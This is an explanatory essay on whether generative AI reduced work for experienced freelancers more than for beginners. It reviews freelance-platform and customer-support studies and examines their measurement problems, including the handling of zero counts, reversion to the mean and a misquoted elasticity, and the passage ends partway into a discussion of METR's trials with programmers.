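# Why generative AI may hurt experienced workers more than novices

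## What advantage does experience give a worker?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or computer code on request. Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the best-known example, on November 30, 2022, economists began to study how generative AI was affecting demand for human work. Some of the earliest evidence came from freelance platforms, where clients hire independent workers online for short jobs. Surprisingly, two of these studies suggested that workers with more experience or a better record lost more than beginners did. *AI and Jobs* (Qiao, Rui and Xiong, 2023) found this among translators, and *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) found signs of it among writers and designers. Judging this finding requires knowing what experience was worth to a freelancer before generative AI.

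Economists count experience as part of human capital, along with education and technical skill. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) starts from the tradition of Gary Becker and Jacob Mincer, in which human capital explains much of why some people produce and earn more than others. The experience premium is the extra pay or work that a worker gets for having more experience than another in the same occupation. In *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Scott Davis calculated the premium in 205 occupations from official US estimates of entry-level and experienced wages. The median was 40 percent. The premium was under 10 percent for fast-food cooks and dry cleaners, and over 100 percent for lawyers, credit analysts and marketing specialists. Occupations more exposed to AI tended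 to have higher premiums, though with a good deal of variation, so AI is most likely to change the value of experience in the occupations where a change would matter most.

The skill premium, unlike the experience premium, compares workers by skill or schooling, usually college graduates with high-school graduates. The Minneapolis Fed's *What happened to the college wage premium?* puts the American figure at about 39 percent in 1980 and 79 percent in 2000, after which it stalled. More recently, José Azar, Mireia Giné and Javier Sanz-Espín report a drop from 0.626 in 2022 to 0.575 in 2026, in an abstract reprinted in *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026) on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. If these are differences in logarithms, as such figures usually are, they amount to roughly 87 and 78 percent. A new graduate of 22 has the skill premium but no experience premium,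 so the two can move in opposite directions.

Experience gives a freelancer three advantages. The first is better or faster work. A translator who has done four hundred jobs knows the terminology, makes fewer mistakes and finishes sooner. The second is a reputation that clients can see. They cannot watch her translate before they hire her, so they judge her ability by signals, such as reviews, that are visible in advance. The third is market share, the part of all jobs or spending in a market that goes to her. Some clients come back, and others find her first because she already has so much work. She could keep that share for a while even if a newcomer translated just as well.

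AI might erode any of these advantages without affecting the others, but the usual measures of experience don't separate them. Qiao and colleagues classify freelancers as experienced if they had accepted more jobs than the median before ChatGPT's release. That number reflects practice, reputation and market share. Hui and colleagues use several measures, including past jobs, past income, the skill level earlier clients had asked for, success rate and hourly rate. They acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the platform's top freelancers are highly skilled compared with the wider population.

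### How a freelance platform works

Much of this research draws on Upwork, a site that matches clients with freelancers for work such as writing, translation, design, software and accounting. A client posts a job with a description, a timeline and either a fixed price or an hourly rate. To send a proposal, a freelancer spends tokens called Connects, according to Upwork's *About Connects*. Freelancers can also bid extra Connects in an auction for the first four places in the client's list. Clients can instead search the profiles and invite someone directly. A profile shows the freelancer's self-description, skill tags, education, earlier employment, portfolio, reviews and posted hourly rate.

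Of the 2.26 million contracts that Siddiq and Zhang collected, 61 percent had a fixed price and 39 percent paid by the hour. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026), an OpenAI analysis of Upwork data, points out that an hourly contract shows the price of a worker's time separately from the amount of time the client buys. A fixed price combines the two. Experience can therefore bring a higher rate, more hours or more contracts, and a freelancer can lose a lot of work while the rate on her profile stays the same.

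When a job ends, the client leaves a rating and a comment. Upwork summarizes a freelancer's history in a Job Success Score, a percentage calculated over the past 6, 12 and 24 months, and displays the best of the three. Larger contracts count for more, and long relationships with clients help. A score of 90 or more is excellent, while a freelancer with a score below 79 may struggle to win new clients. About the top tenth of freelancers hold the Top Rated badge, which requires, among other things, a current score of at least 90 percent, $1,000 in earnings over twelve months and some activity in the past 90 days.

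Among freelancers, reputation and market share reinforce each other. According to Upwork's *What is a Job Success Score*, a high score lifts a freelancer in the search results and brings more invitations, and more jobs mean more chances to collect good reviews. Siddiq and Zhang found, as the UCLA Anderson Review reports, that until ChatGPT's release clients clearly favoured people with better qualifications, track records and self-descriptions. Work is also spread very unevenly. The 49,610 freelancers in their study, all of whom had opened a contract in 2022, averaged 2.17 contracts a quarter, yet across all of them, more than half of the recorded quarters had no contracts.

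Economists like such markets because effects show up early. A firm with salaried translators is unlikely to dismiss them the month a new program is released. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, by the same three economists, argues that early adoption may not appear in conventional employment statistics, because employment contracts are rigid and ordinary jobs bundle many tasks, some of which AI cannot do. On Upwork, every job is a new hiring decision with a public record of who got it. However, Hui and colleagues cannot see what freelancers earn elsewhere (though they cite evidence that few people work on several platforms) or accounts that closed before they collected their data in April 2023.

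### Exposure, displacement and productivity

Economists predict which workers AI should affect using exposure scores, which estimate how much of an occupation's work generative AI can do or speed up. Siddiq and Zhang use scores from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, which run from 0 to 1 and give the share of an occupation's tasks for which a language model alone could cut the time by at least half without loss of quality. Photography scores 0.02, accounting 0.20 and legal translation 0.80. The average freelancer in Siddiq and Zhang's sample scores 0.25. Brookings cites an estimate from Eloundou and colleagues that language models could affect at least a tenth of tasks for about 80 percent of American workers, and more than half of tasks for 19 percent.

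A worker with a high score may end up with more work or less. Suppose a machine draft cuts a ten-hour translation to five hours. The translator can now take on twice as many jobs, or charge less and still come out ahead. This is the productivity effect, the gain to workers when technology lets them do the job faster or more cheaply. But the client can use the same machine, and if the draft is good enough, he may not hire anyone. That loss of demand is the displacement effect. Qiao and colleagues, who borrow both terms from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, found that the displacement effect was stronger among translators and the productivity effect was stronger among web developers.

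### Comparing before and after

The standard method in this literature is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a less affected group over the same period. It needs four numbers. Here they are invented:

| Average jobs per quarter | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translators | 10 | 7 | −3 |
| Construction designers | 8 | 7 | −1 |

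Translators lost three jobs, but something other than AI, such as a general cut in clients' budgets, may have reduced work for everyone. The designers, whose work ChatGPT hardly affects, lost one. Subtracting the designers' change from the translators' gives −3 − (−1) = −2, so the economist attributes the loss of two jobs to ChatGPT.

The subtraction is sound only if translators would also have lost one job had ChatGPT never appeared. Economists call this the parallel-trends assumption. It can't be tested directly, so researchers check whether the groups followed similar trends before ChatGPT's release. Qiao and colleagues matched translators with construction designers who had similar records and prices, and found no significant difference in trend from May to October 2022. Siddiq and Zhang test whether work fell more for freelancers with higher exposure scores, rather than comparing two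 separate groups.

Whether experienced workers or beginners were hurt more can depend on whether losses are measured as a number of jobs or as a share of each worker's jobs. Suppose an experienced translator loses three of her fifteen jobs to ChatGPT and a beginner loses one of his two. She has lost more jobs, but he has lost a larger share of his work, half compared with her fifth.

Most studies compare proportional changes, using the logarithm of jobs or earnings. A coefficient *b* then corresponds to a proportional change of e^*b* − 1. For the number of jobs that translators accepted, Qiao and colleagues estimate a coefficient of −0.094, which is a fall of 9.0 percent. Only small coefficients can be read directly as approximate percentages. The coefficient for web developers' earnings, 0.510, means a rise of 66.5 percent.

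Months with no jobs complicate this, because zero has no logarithm. Siddiq and Zhang add one to every count before taking the logarithm, and read their coefficient of −0.0725 as a 7.0 percent loss of contracts for the most exposed freelancers compared with unexposed ones. Hui and colleagues use a similar transformation. A rise from no jobs to one can't be expressed as a percentage, however. *Logs with zeros?* (2022), a methodological paper, shows that any average that can handle zeros must implicitly assign a value to that step, and that the result can change with the units of measurement.

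This problem affects comparisons of veterans with beginners. Suppose an experienced freelancer goes from ten contracts to eight. Among ten beginners, the number with one contract falls from five to four, and the rest have none. Both the veteran and the beginners lose a fifth of their contracts, but if one is added to every count before taking logarithms, the measured fall is about 18 percent for the veteran and about 7 percent for the beginners. The calculation can therefore make experienced workers look harder hit when they are not. Hui and colleagues repeated their main estimates with methods that don't require changing the zeros, and the results largely held, but those estimates are for the average freelancer.

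### The usual expectation and two explanations for its opposite

Most economists would have expected AI to hurt beginners first. Hui and colleagues summarize earlier research suggesting that highly skilled workers weather shocks better than others, and that technology mainly replaces people who do routine work. Davis applies a similar argument to AI, distinguishing codified knowledge, which is found in textbooks, from tacit knowledge, which people pick up on the job. If AI can reproduce only codified knowledge, it replaces what new graduates offer employers. Experienced workers find the tasks that rely on codified knowledge easy, and handing them to AI frees time for harder ones.

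Qiao and colleagues admit that their result for translators looks counterintuitive, and they offer two explanations. ChatGPT may translate so well that experience now gives little competitive advantage, in which case experienced translators lose more than beginners because they used to win a larger share of the market. Alternatively, experienced translators may be quicker to foresee the threat and may be leaving by choice, an idea that draws on research into how manufacturers leave markets. The later journal version, Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, leans towards the second explanation in its abstract, where experienced translators "seem more likely to exit the market".

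Their measure, however, is the number of jobs a translator accepts in a month. A veteran who sends twenty proposals and wins nothing scores zero, as does one who has found a salaried job and stopped looking. Records of proposals would help to separate the two, since only the first would still be bidding.

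## Did generative AI hurt experienced freelancers more?

The claim that generative AI hurt experienced freelancers more comes from two studies of freelance work in 2022 and 2023. Qiao and colleagues found that translators with many past jobs lost more work than translators with fewer. Hui and colleagues found that more successful writers and designers lost somewhat more than the rest by most measures of success, but not when success was measured by the number of past jobs. Both studies measure losses in logarithms, adjusted to handle months without work, and this adjustment tends to exaggerate the losses of busy freelancers. Experienced freelancers may therefore have lost more jobs than others but about the same share of their jobs.

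### Translators and web developers

Qiao and colleagues collected their data from a popular, unnamed freelance platform. It sorts freelancers into narrow specialties and shows each one's whole work history, so the researchers could count the jobs each person accepted each month. They gathered records for 7,181 translators, 13,230 web developers and 6,293 construction designers, and dropped everyone who had accepted no job before November 2022. They counted only jobs in a freelancer's main occupation, which made up 64.5 percent of translators' jobs. They compared May to October 2022 with January to October 2023, leaving out November and December 2022 because of the holidays and in case people changed their behaviour just before ChatGPT's release.

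Most freelancers on the platform work very little. The average translator accepted 0.43 translation jobs a month and earned $112 from them.

The researchers matched translators with construction designers using a propensity score, the estimated probability that someone with a given record is a translator rather than a designer. The score combines length of experience, number of jobs, average price, hourly rate and average rating, all from before the release. The researchers compared each translator with the designer whose score was closest and dropped translators without a close match, which left 2,276 workers across the two occupations.

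The matched workers were fairly well established. The average logarithm of their past jobs was about 3, or roughly 20 jobs. The study split workers by experience at the median number of past jobs, so many in the lower half were not beginners. Everyone in the study had joined the platform before ChatGPT appeared.

On average, translators' jobs fell by 9 percent and their earnings by 30 percent compared with designers'. The loss of jobs grew from about 7 percent in January 2023 to 13 percent in September. Other methods give smaller estimates of the average job loss. It is 6 percent if each market has its own time trend, and 5 percent with a synthetic control, which builds the comparison group as a weighted mix of designers. In the conference version of the study, *AI and Freelancers* (2025), weighting the workers instead of matching them gives a loss of 4 percent. The researchers report the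 split by experience only for the matched sample, which has the largest average loss.

They estimated the loss for less experienced workers and the additional loss for experienced ones. The figures below are log changes relative to matched construction designers.

| | Less experienced | Extra change for the experienced | Experienced, in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translators' jobs | −0.044 | −0.102 | −0.146 |
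| Translators' earnings | −0.235 | −0.241 | −0.476 |
| Web developers' jobs | +0.058 | +0.009 | +0.067 |
| Web developers' earnings | +0.530 | −0.042 | +0.488 |

In percentage terms, less experienced translators lost about 4 percent of their jobs and experienced ones about 14 percent. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, since the standard error of the extra loss is 0.028, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 5 to 15 percent. Experienced translators also appear to have lost more of their earnings, 38 percent against 21 percent, but that gap is much less certain, and the data are compatible with no gap at all. Among web developers, who gained work after the release, experience made no detectable difference.

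The preprint lists these earnings figures under a different heading. In its table that splits workers by experience, the column with −0.235 and −0.241 is labelled as the share of a worker's jobs that were in the main occupation, and the column labelled earnings holds much smaller numbers. The two headings have almost certainly been swapped. Experienced and less experienced workers each make up about half of the sample, so the average of their two changes should be close to the change for everyone. The average of −0.235 and −0.476 is −0.356, which nearly matches the overall change in earnings (−0.353) and is far from the overall change in the share of jobs (−0.057). The columns' measures of statistical fit match in the same way. The conference version repeats the headings, so a reader who takes them literally would conclude that experienced translators' extra loss of earnings was about 5 percent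 and statistically significant, when it was about 21 percent and only marginally significant.

Qiao and colleagues also studied eleven other markets and found that business writers lost about 8 percent of their jobs, while financial planners, project managers and photographers gained jobs. But they compared workers by experience only in translation and web development. The evidence that experience was a disadvantage therefore comes only from translation, where the researchers say ChatGPT could already do most of the work.

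### Writers and designers

Hui and colleagues used a much larger sample, from Upwork. They downloaded all 568,647 searchable profiles in 215 occupations. They kept freelancers who worked in a single field and had completed at least one job, and removed those whose first payment looked suspicious, since some freelancers arrange fake jobs to build up a history. About 80,000 people remained. In the sample used to study ChatGPT, freelancers found new work in 18 percent of months and averaged 0.35 jobs and $181 a month.

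The researchers compared freelancers who offered writing, editing and proofreading with freelancers in less affected occupations from January 2022 to April 2023. After ChatGPT's release, the writers' monthly jobs fell by 2 percent and their income by 5.2 percent. The researchers then repeated the comparison for designers, image editors and artists, starting from OpenAI's release of the image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022. The results were almost the same, with jobs down by 2.1 percent and income by 5.2 percent. Because the two releases came at different times and affected different people, a coincidental slump in one occupation is a less likely explanation.

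Hui and colleagues could not observe quality directly, so they used six proxies for it and estimated whether a higher value went with a larger loss. The table gives the extra change associated with a higher value of each proxy. An asterisk marks estimates that are statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

| Measure | Writers' jobs | Writers' income | Designers' jobs | Designers' income |
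|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of past jobs | −0.002 | −0.015 | +0.004 | +0.007 |
| Past income | −0.005* | −0.017 | −0.011* | −0.033* |
| Skill level clients asked for | −0.012* | −0.027 | −0.031* | −0.088* |
| Top Rated badge | −0.024* | −0.087* | −0.005 | −0.039 |
| Hourly rate | −0.010* | −0.043* | −0.005 | −0.014 |
| Success rate | −0.028* | −0.107* | −0.025* | −0.097* |

The rows use different units, so a larger number does not mean a stronger relationship. The badge is the easiest to read because a freelancer either has it or doesn't. Writers without it lost about 5 percent of their income, and writers with it lost about 13 percent. The estimates also imply that a writer who charged $75 an hour lost about 11 percent more income than one who charged $5. The skill level is the average level that past clients specified, from 1 for entry level to 3 for expert. It is available for only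 about half of the observations because many job postings are private.

Almost all the estimates are negative, so Hui and colleagues conclude that quality gave no protection. They are more careful about the stronger claim that top freelancers suffered disproportionately. In the abstract of the published version, they report "suggestive evidence" for it, and they note in the paper that many of the estimates, especially for income, are not statistically significant.

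### Experienced is not the same as highly rated

People who cite these studies often treat experienced freelancers and highly rated ones as the same group. *From Producing to Validating* (2026), a paper on how AI erodes freelancers' skills, describes Hui and colleagues' result as being about "experienced, top-rated freelancers". But Hui and colleagues found no significant extra loss in any of the four columns for only one of their six measures, the number of past jobs, which is the most direct measure of experience in their data. One freelancer can have a badge after a modest number of jobs, and another can have a long history and mediocre reviews.

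The number of past jobs is also the only measure that resembles Qiao and colleagues' definition, and here the two studies' results differ. Hui and colleagues estimate that a writer with ten times as many past jobs as another lost only about half a percent more work. Allowing for statistical error, the extra loss could be about 2 percent, which would double the average writer's loss but is still small next to the extra 10 percent that experienced translators lost. The results may differ because ChatGPT could do more of a typical translator's job than of a typical writer's. Timing may also explain the difference, since Hui and colleagues' data stop in April 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, while Qiao and colleagues' continue to October, and the translators' losses were still growing.

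The measures of quality are also less selective than they sound. Upwork says about a tenth of its freelancers hold the Top Rated badge, but 34 percent of the freelancers in Hui and colleagues' sample held it, so "top freelancers" here means roughly the more established third.

Success rate has a similar problem. It is the only measure with a significant extra loss in all four columns, so much of the argument depends on it. Its average in the sample is 0.62 and its standard deviation is 0.46, which is close to the largest possible for a number between 0 and 1 with that average. These figures fit a sample in which about 65 percent of freelancers had a success rate near 96 percent and the rest had zero. The zeros are probably missing scores, since it is hard to believe that a third of the freelancers failed at every job. If so, the comparison is mostly between freelancers with and without a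 recent record on the platform, and it can show little about whether excellent writers lost more than average ones.

### A figure a hundred times too large

The most widely repeated result from this research appears in INFORMS's press release *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* (2025). In it, Xiang Hui, one of the paper's authors, says that for every 1 percent increase in a freelancer's past earnings, monthly income fell by an additional 1.7 percent and job opportunities by 0.5 percent. The same statement appears in the paper, which INFORMS published.

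The statement is based on the estimates of −0.017 and −0.005 in the table's row for past income. Hui and colleagues transformed both past and current income with a function that behaves like a logarithm for all but very small amounts. When both quantities are in logarithms, the coefficient shows the percent change in one for a 1 percent change in the other. A writer whose past earnings were 1 percent higher therefore lost an additional 0.017 percent of income, a hundredth of the quoted figure. The statement would be right if past income had been measured in units of 1 percent.

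A writer who had earned twice as much as another lost about 1.2 percent more of her income (the natural logarithm of 2 is 0.693, and 0.693 × 0.017 is about 0.012). A writer who had earned ten times as much would have lost about 4 percent more.

The quoted version leads to impossible results. It takes about 70 increases of 1 percent to double a writer's past earnings. If each increase meant losing a further 1.7 percent of income, a writer with twice the past earnings would have lost an additional 70 percent. The average loss among all writers was 5.2 percent.

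Taken at face value, the corrected estimates imply a loss of about 6 percent for a writer who had earned $100 on the platform, 10 percent for one with $1,000 and 13 percent for one with $10,000. The loss rises slowly with past earnings, and even that pattern is uncertain because the coefficient of −0.017 is significant only at the 10 percent level. The slope for designers is about twice as steep and has stronger statistical support. Still, the INFORMS release lists "Top Performers are Hit Hardest" among its key points, which suggests a much larger difference than either estimate supports.

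### Can equal losses look unequal?

How a study treats zeros matters a great deal when a typical freelancer finds no work in most months. Qiao and colleagues kept the empty months. They followed 2,276 workers for 16 months and report 36,416 observations, which is one per worker per month. They must have changed the zeros before taking logarithms, most likely by adding one to every count, but they do not describe the step. Hui and colleagues report using the inverse hyperbolic sine, ln(*x* + √(*x*² + 1)), which equals zero when *x* is zero and runs parallel to the logarithm when *x* is large.

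Either adjustment makes the same proportional loss look larger for a busy freelancer than for one with little work. This could explain why experienced translators appeared to lose 14 percent of their jobs and the others only 4 percent. Suppose that before ChatGPT the experienced half averaged one job a month and the other half 0.18. These numbers are invented, but they are plausible given the average of 0.43 for all translators on the platform. If both groups then lose 27 percent of their jobs, the experienced group falls from 1 to 0.73 and the other from 0.18 to 0.1314. If the researcher adds one before taking logarithms, the first fall is ln(2) − ln(1.73) = 0.145 and the second is ln(1.18) − ln(1.1314) = 0.042. Qiao and colleagues estimated 0.146 and 0.044. Their result is what we would expect if both groups lost the same share of their work and the experienced translators had been about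 five or six times as busy. If they had been only twice as busy, experience would still have been a real disadvantage. Checking this requires each group's average number of jobs before the release, but the paper's summary of the data gives only the average for all translators.

The earnings figures are even harder to interpret as percentages. A month without work counts as zero, while a month with $300 in earnings counts as ln(301), or 5.7. If the researchers had recorded earnings in cents, the $300 month would count as 10.3. The estimated change in earnings therefore depends mainly on the number of months without work and on the currency unit. The estimated fall of 0.353 for all translators is about what six more months without work in every hundred would produce. The equivalent is about eight months for the experienced half and about four for the less experienced half. Whether eight is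 proportionally worse than four again depends on how many months each group used to work.

The adjustment can make a large difference, as Hui and colleagues' data show. To check their main result, they ran a Poisson regression, which models the number of jobs directly and can handle zeros. The estimated drop in writers' jobs was 14 percent, compared with 2 percent in the main result. Qiao and colleagues found a similar discrepancy among business writers. The estimated loss per worker was 8 percent, but the total number of jobs clients filled in that market each week fell by 24 percent.

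These checks cannot show which group lost more. A Poisson regression and a count of all jobs both give more weight to freelancers with a lot of work. The larger losses they show could mean that the logarithms understated everyone's losses, or that busy freelancers lost a larger share. A Poisson regression run separately for experienced and less experienced freelancers would distinguish these explanations, but neither study reports one.

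The same doubt applies to the Top Rated badge. Upwork requires badge holders to have earned at least $1,000 over twelve months, so they are almost bound to be busier than other freelancers. The estimated fall in jobs was 0.041 for writers with the badge and 0.017 for those without. The adjustment could easily produce this 2.4-fold difference even if both groups lost the same proportion of their jobs.

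### Lucky years and late measurements

A second statistical problem would exist even if the logarithms were perfect. Suppose two writers are equally good, but one happened to win a large contract in the autumn of 2022. The contract raises her past income, so the researcher classifies her as more successful. In 2023 her luck is ordinary and her income falls back, while the other writer's stays the same. It looks as if ChatGPT hurt the more successful writer more, though it had nothing to do with the fall. This is reversion to the mean, which occurs whenever researchers sort people by a result that depends partly on chance and then track them.

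Qiao and colleagues checked whether successful people in unaffected occupations also fell back, as reversion to the mean would predict. Their regression allows for a difference between experienced workers and others after the release that is common to all occupations, and among construction designers the difference in jobs was 0.008, close to zero. They also sorted people by all the jobs they had ever done rather than by their latest results, which probably reduced reversion to the mean. Reversion to the mean is therefore not a convincing explanation of the translators' result.

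Hui and colleagues' result is more vulnerable. Their tables show how much more the successful writers lost than other writers did, but include no estimate for successful freelancers in the comparison occupations. If the regressions don't account for how those freelancers fared, any general tendency for successful freelancers to fall back after a good year would appear in the table as an effect of AI. Past income is probably the measure most prone to this problem, because it includes earnings from the baseline months.

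The badge, the success rate and the hourly rate have a different weakness. Hui and colleagues saw each profile only once, in April 2023, almost five months after ChatGPT's release and a year after DALL-E 2's. By then AI may have changed the measures themselves. A writer who had lost most of her clients might also have lost her badge, and counting her among the freelancers without badges would make the badge holders' losses look smaller than they were. That error would work against the study's finding. The hourly rate could mislead in either direction. If writers who cut their rates kept their clients, the writers still charging high rates in April would be those who had refused to cut them, and their losses would reflect that decision more than their quality. But if writers cut their rates only once they were desperate, the low-rate group would include those who had lost the most work.

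### The explanations that Hui and colleagues offer

If successful freelancers really did lose more, Hui and colleagues suggest one possible reason: these freelancers may do different work that AI can replace more easily. This is conceivable for writers who succeeded by producing clean, conventional text to order. But it does not fit well with the usual idea that clients give their hardest jobs to the best people, and the researchers could not test it with their data.

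Another possibility is that weaker freelancers adopted AI more readily or gained more from it, so they worked faster or better and recovered some of the demand that everyone had lost to it. Hui and colleagues cite experiments on writing and customer service that support the idea that AI helps less skilled workers most. The Upwork data do not record who used AI, so they cannot show whether this happened there.

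The third explanation is price. Freelancers with better records charged more per job, and they did not lower their prices significantly after the release. If a client can get an acceptable article almost free, a writer who charges $500 has a larger price gap to close than one who charges $50, and she loses more work unless she lowers her price. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a similar pattern among translators, whose earnings fell while their prices did not change significantly.

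This explanation fits the writers well, since those with higher hourly rates lost more, but it fits the designers badly, since their extra loss for a higher rate was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The evidence on prices is also rough, because Hui and colleagues divided a freelancer's monthly income by the number of jobs. That measure mixes hourly and fixed-price work and gives a price only when somebody was hired. A writer who offered discounts to everyone, but lost her small jobs and kept the large ones, would appear to have held or even raised her prices.

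If price is the reason, experienced freelancers were hurt more only because they charged more. A newcomer who asked the same rate would have been equally exposed, and a veteran could have protected herself with a discount. If instead weaker freelancers used AI to narrow the gap in quality, a discount would have helped her only as much as it made up for her smaller lead. Hui and colleagues say they cannot tell how much each mechanism matters, because they do not observe job postings, wages or the use of AI. They also cannot separate a fall in clients' demand from a fall in the work that freelancers were seeking.

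### Results from other studies

Other research on freelance platforms confirms the average losses more clearly than any pattern by experience. *Who Is AI Replacing?*, by Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, found that within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts on a leading platform for writing and coding jobs prone to automation had fallen by 21 percent compared with posts for jobs that depend on manual skills. The fall also increased competition among the remaining freelancers. The post counts show that less work was available, but not whether newcomers or veterans lost more of it.

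A study that did separate stronger workers from weaker ones suggests that AI hurt the weaker ones more. In 2022 Lysyakov and Viswanathan, whom Qiao and colleagues cite, examined the effect of an earlier image-generating AI on a crowdsourcing platform. Lower-tier designers tended to leave, while higher-tier ones could become more engaged.

Qiao and colleagues followed individual translators and tested whether those with longer records lost more. Neither the count of job posts nor the study of designers repeats that comparison. Siddiq and Zhang's 2026 study of Upwork comes closer, but it mainly examines what clients now look for when they hire. The finding about experienced translators therefore still comes from one platform, one occupation and the first ten months of 2023, when clients were only beginning to learn what ChatGPT could do.

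## When does AI shrink the lead of skilled workers?

One of Hui and colleagues' explanations was that weaker freelancers gained more from using AI than stronger ones. Economists call this levelling because the tool narrows differences in performance. If a beginner with ChatGPT translates almost as well as a veteran, clients have less reason to pay extra for the veteran. Experiments in customer support and office writing show that AI often levels performance. But the workers in these experiments kept their jobs and used the tool themselves, whereas a freelancer's client can also use it instead of hiring anyone.

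### Customer support

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025, is the most informative study on experience. It followed 5,172 customer support agents at a large software company, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from small American businesses by text chat. The company gave some agents an assistant, built on an OpenAI language model, that suggested replies during the chat. Agents could send, edit or ignore them.

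Only two people ran the training sessions for the assistant, so agents received it at different times, mostly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. The researchers could therefore use difference-in-differences to compare agents who had the assistant with agents who did not have it yet. Agents had been resolving about 2.0 problems an hour, and the assistant raised that by 0.3, or 15 percent.

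Agents with less than a month of service gained the most, resolving 0.7 more problems an hour. Those with more than a year gained nothing, and the quality of their chats fell slightly. Similarly, the least skilled fifth of agents improved by 36 percent, while the most skilled fifth did not improve. The researchers held skill constant when they compared agents by length of service, and length of service constant when they compared them by skill, so inexperience and low skill each seem to increase the gain separately.

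AI also helped agents become good at the job faster. Agents without the assistant took eight to ten months to go from solving 1.8 problems an hour to about 2.5, while those who had it from their first day reached 2.5 in two months. If clients or employers pay for experience because it takes time to acquire, a tool that replaces six months of practice makes that practice less valuable.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the assistant worked by passing on the habits of the best agents. The developers trained it on past chats, labelling each with its outcome and marking those from top performers. The model could then learn habits that weren't in any manual, such as asking more questions before settling on a diagnosis. Weaker agents who follow its suggestions adopt some of the strong agents' techniques, while strong agents mostly see techniques they already use.

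Two further results support this account. Once agents had the assistant, the chats of weaker and stronger agents became more alike, with their similarity rising from 0.55 to 0.61 on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. During occasional outages, agents who had used the assistant for several months still worked faster than they had before getting it, but only if they had followed its suggestions closely. Some of them had apparently learned the better technique. However, the researchers call the evidence from the chats suggestive, and the outage estimates are noisy because outages were rare.

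In this study, a veteran is anyone with more than a year in the job, in an industry where an estimated 60 percent of workers leave every year. An agent can learn most of the job in a year. A translator with ten years of legal work has had much longer to learn things that a suggested reply may not convey, so the study can't show how much of her lead a similar tool would remove.

### A randomized trial at Alibaba

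Alibaba tested a similar assistant on Taobao, its online marketplace, in early 2024. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,895 support agents whom the company had randomly chosen to receive the assistant with 3,045 who worked without it. The assistant raised customers' average rating of chats by only 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 5, but this average combines large changes in opposite directions.

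| Agents, by rating before the trial | Effect of the assistant on rating |
|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | +0.81 |
| Second fifth | +0.19 |
| Middle fifth | +0.08 |
| Fourth fifth | no significant change |
| Highest fifth | −0.28 |

Some of this levelling is probably reversion to the mean. Ni and colleagues ranked agents by their ratings in the four weeks before the trial, when an average agent collected only about 33 ratings. The lowest fifth must have included people who had met a run of angry customers and whose ratings would have recovered without AI. Comparing them with equally low-rated agents in the control group should remove that recovery from the estimate. Yet the ratings of low-rated agents who had the assistant rose by 0.80, from 2.18 to 2.98, and the estimated effect is 0.81. That would mean that low-rated agents in the control group did not recover at all, which is hard to believe.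 This check is rough, because the two figures average over agents in slightly different ways.

The best agents' customers became slightly more likely to come back with the same problem within three days, which is some evidence of a decline that does not depend on ratings. Ni and colleagues suspect that the assistant encouraged these agents to start more chats at once, which made them slower to return to the customers they already had. Using the assistant increased the time the best agents spent away in other chats by 27 percent, though this estimate is only marginally significant. The best agents used the assistant in 18 percent of chats, compared with 39 percent for the weakest agents.

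None of the Taobao agents had been in the job for a year, and they averaged about four months, so the trial compares better beginners with worse ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' comparison by length of service is more useful here. It is also less vulnerable to reversion to the mean, because a lucky run of customers doesn't change how long someone has worked.

### Writing with ChatGPT

Levelling happened differently in an experiment that Noy and Zhang ran in early 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, and reported in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. They paid 453 professionals, including marketers, consultants and managers, to do two short writing tasks like those they did at work, such as a press release or a delicate email. Half could use ChatGPT for the second task. Experienced people from the same occupations graded the results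 without knowing who had used it.

People with ChatGPT took 40 percent less time, and their grades rose by 18 percent. Those who had done badly on the first task improved by one or two points on a seven-point scale. Those who had done well kept their high grades and finished about ten minutes sooner. First grades predicted second grades less well for people with ChatGPT (a correlation of 0.14) than for people without it (0.41). Reversion to the mean can't explain the difference, because it would have affected both groups.

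First grades stopped mattering mostly because people handed in what ChatGPT had written. A third of those with access said they submitted its first answer unedited. About half edited it, but on average they spent only 3.3 minutes on the task after pasting it in, and those who edited longer did not get higher grades. Noy and Zhang also had graders mark raw ChatGPT output, and the people who used ChatGPT scored no better than the raw output did.

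The graders in this experiment were largely comparing one ChatGPT text with another, so the weaker writers did not need to learn anything from the stronger ones to narrow the gap. This is bad news for both beginners and veterans whose clients pay for competent general prose, because those clients could have typed in the same request.

Noy and Zhang chose tasks that suit ChatGPT. Each took only a few lines to describe, and none required precise facts or knowledge of a particular company. In a follow-up survey two weeks later, about a third of the participants who were not using ChatGPT at work said it was no use in their job, mostly because it lacked the specific knowledge their writing needed. A freelancer who has worked for the same client for years has that kind of knowledge, but it would not have helped them in the experiment.

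### Experienced programmers

Some economists expect AI to help experienced workers more when it complements what they know, such as how to tell a good answer from a bad one. Experiments suggest that AI can make people's work worse on tasks beyond its abilities. In these cases, AI might widen the gap between strong and weak workers.

Two trials by METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, tested how much AI helps experienced programmers. In the first half of 2025, 16 developers listed 246 tasks from large open-source projects they already worked on, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. The developers expected AI to speed them up, but tasks took 19 percent longer when they could use it (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent longer).

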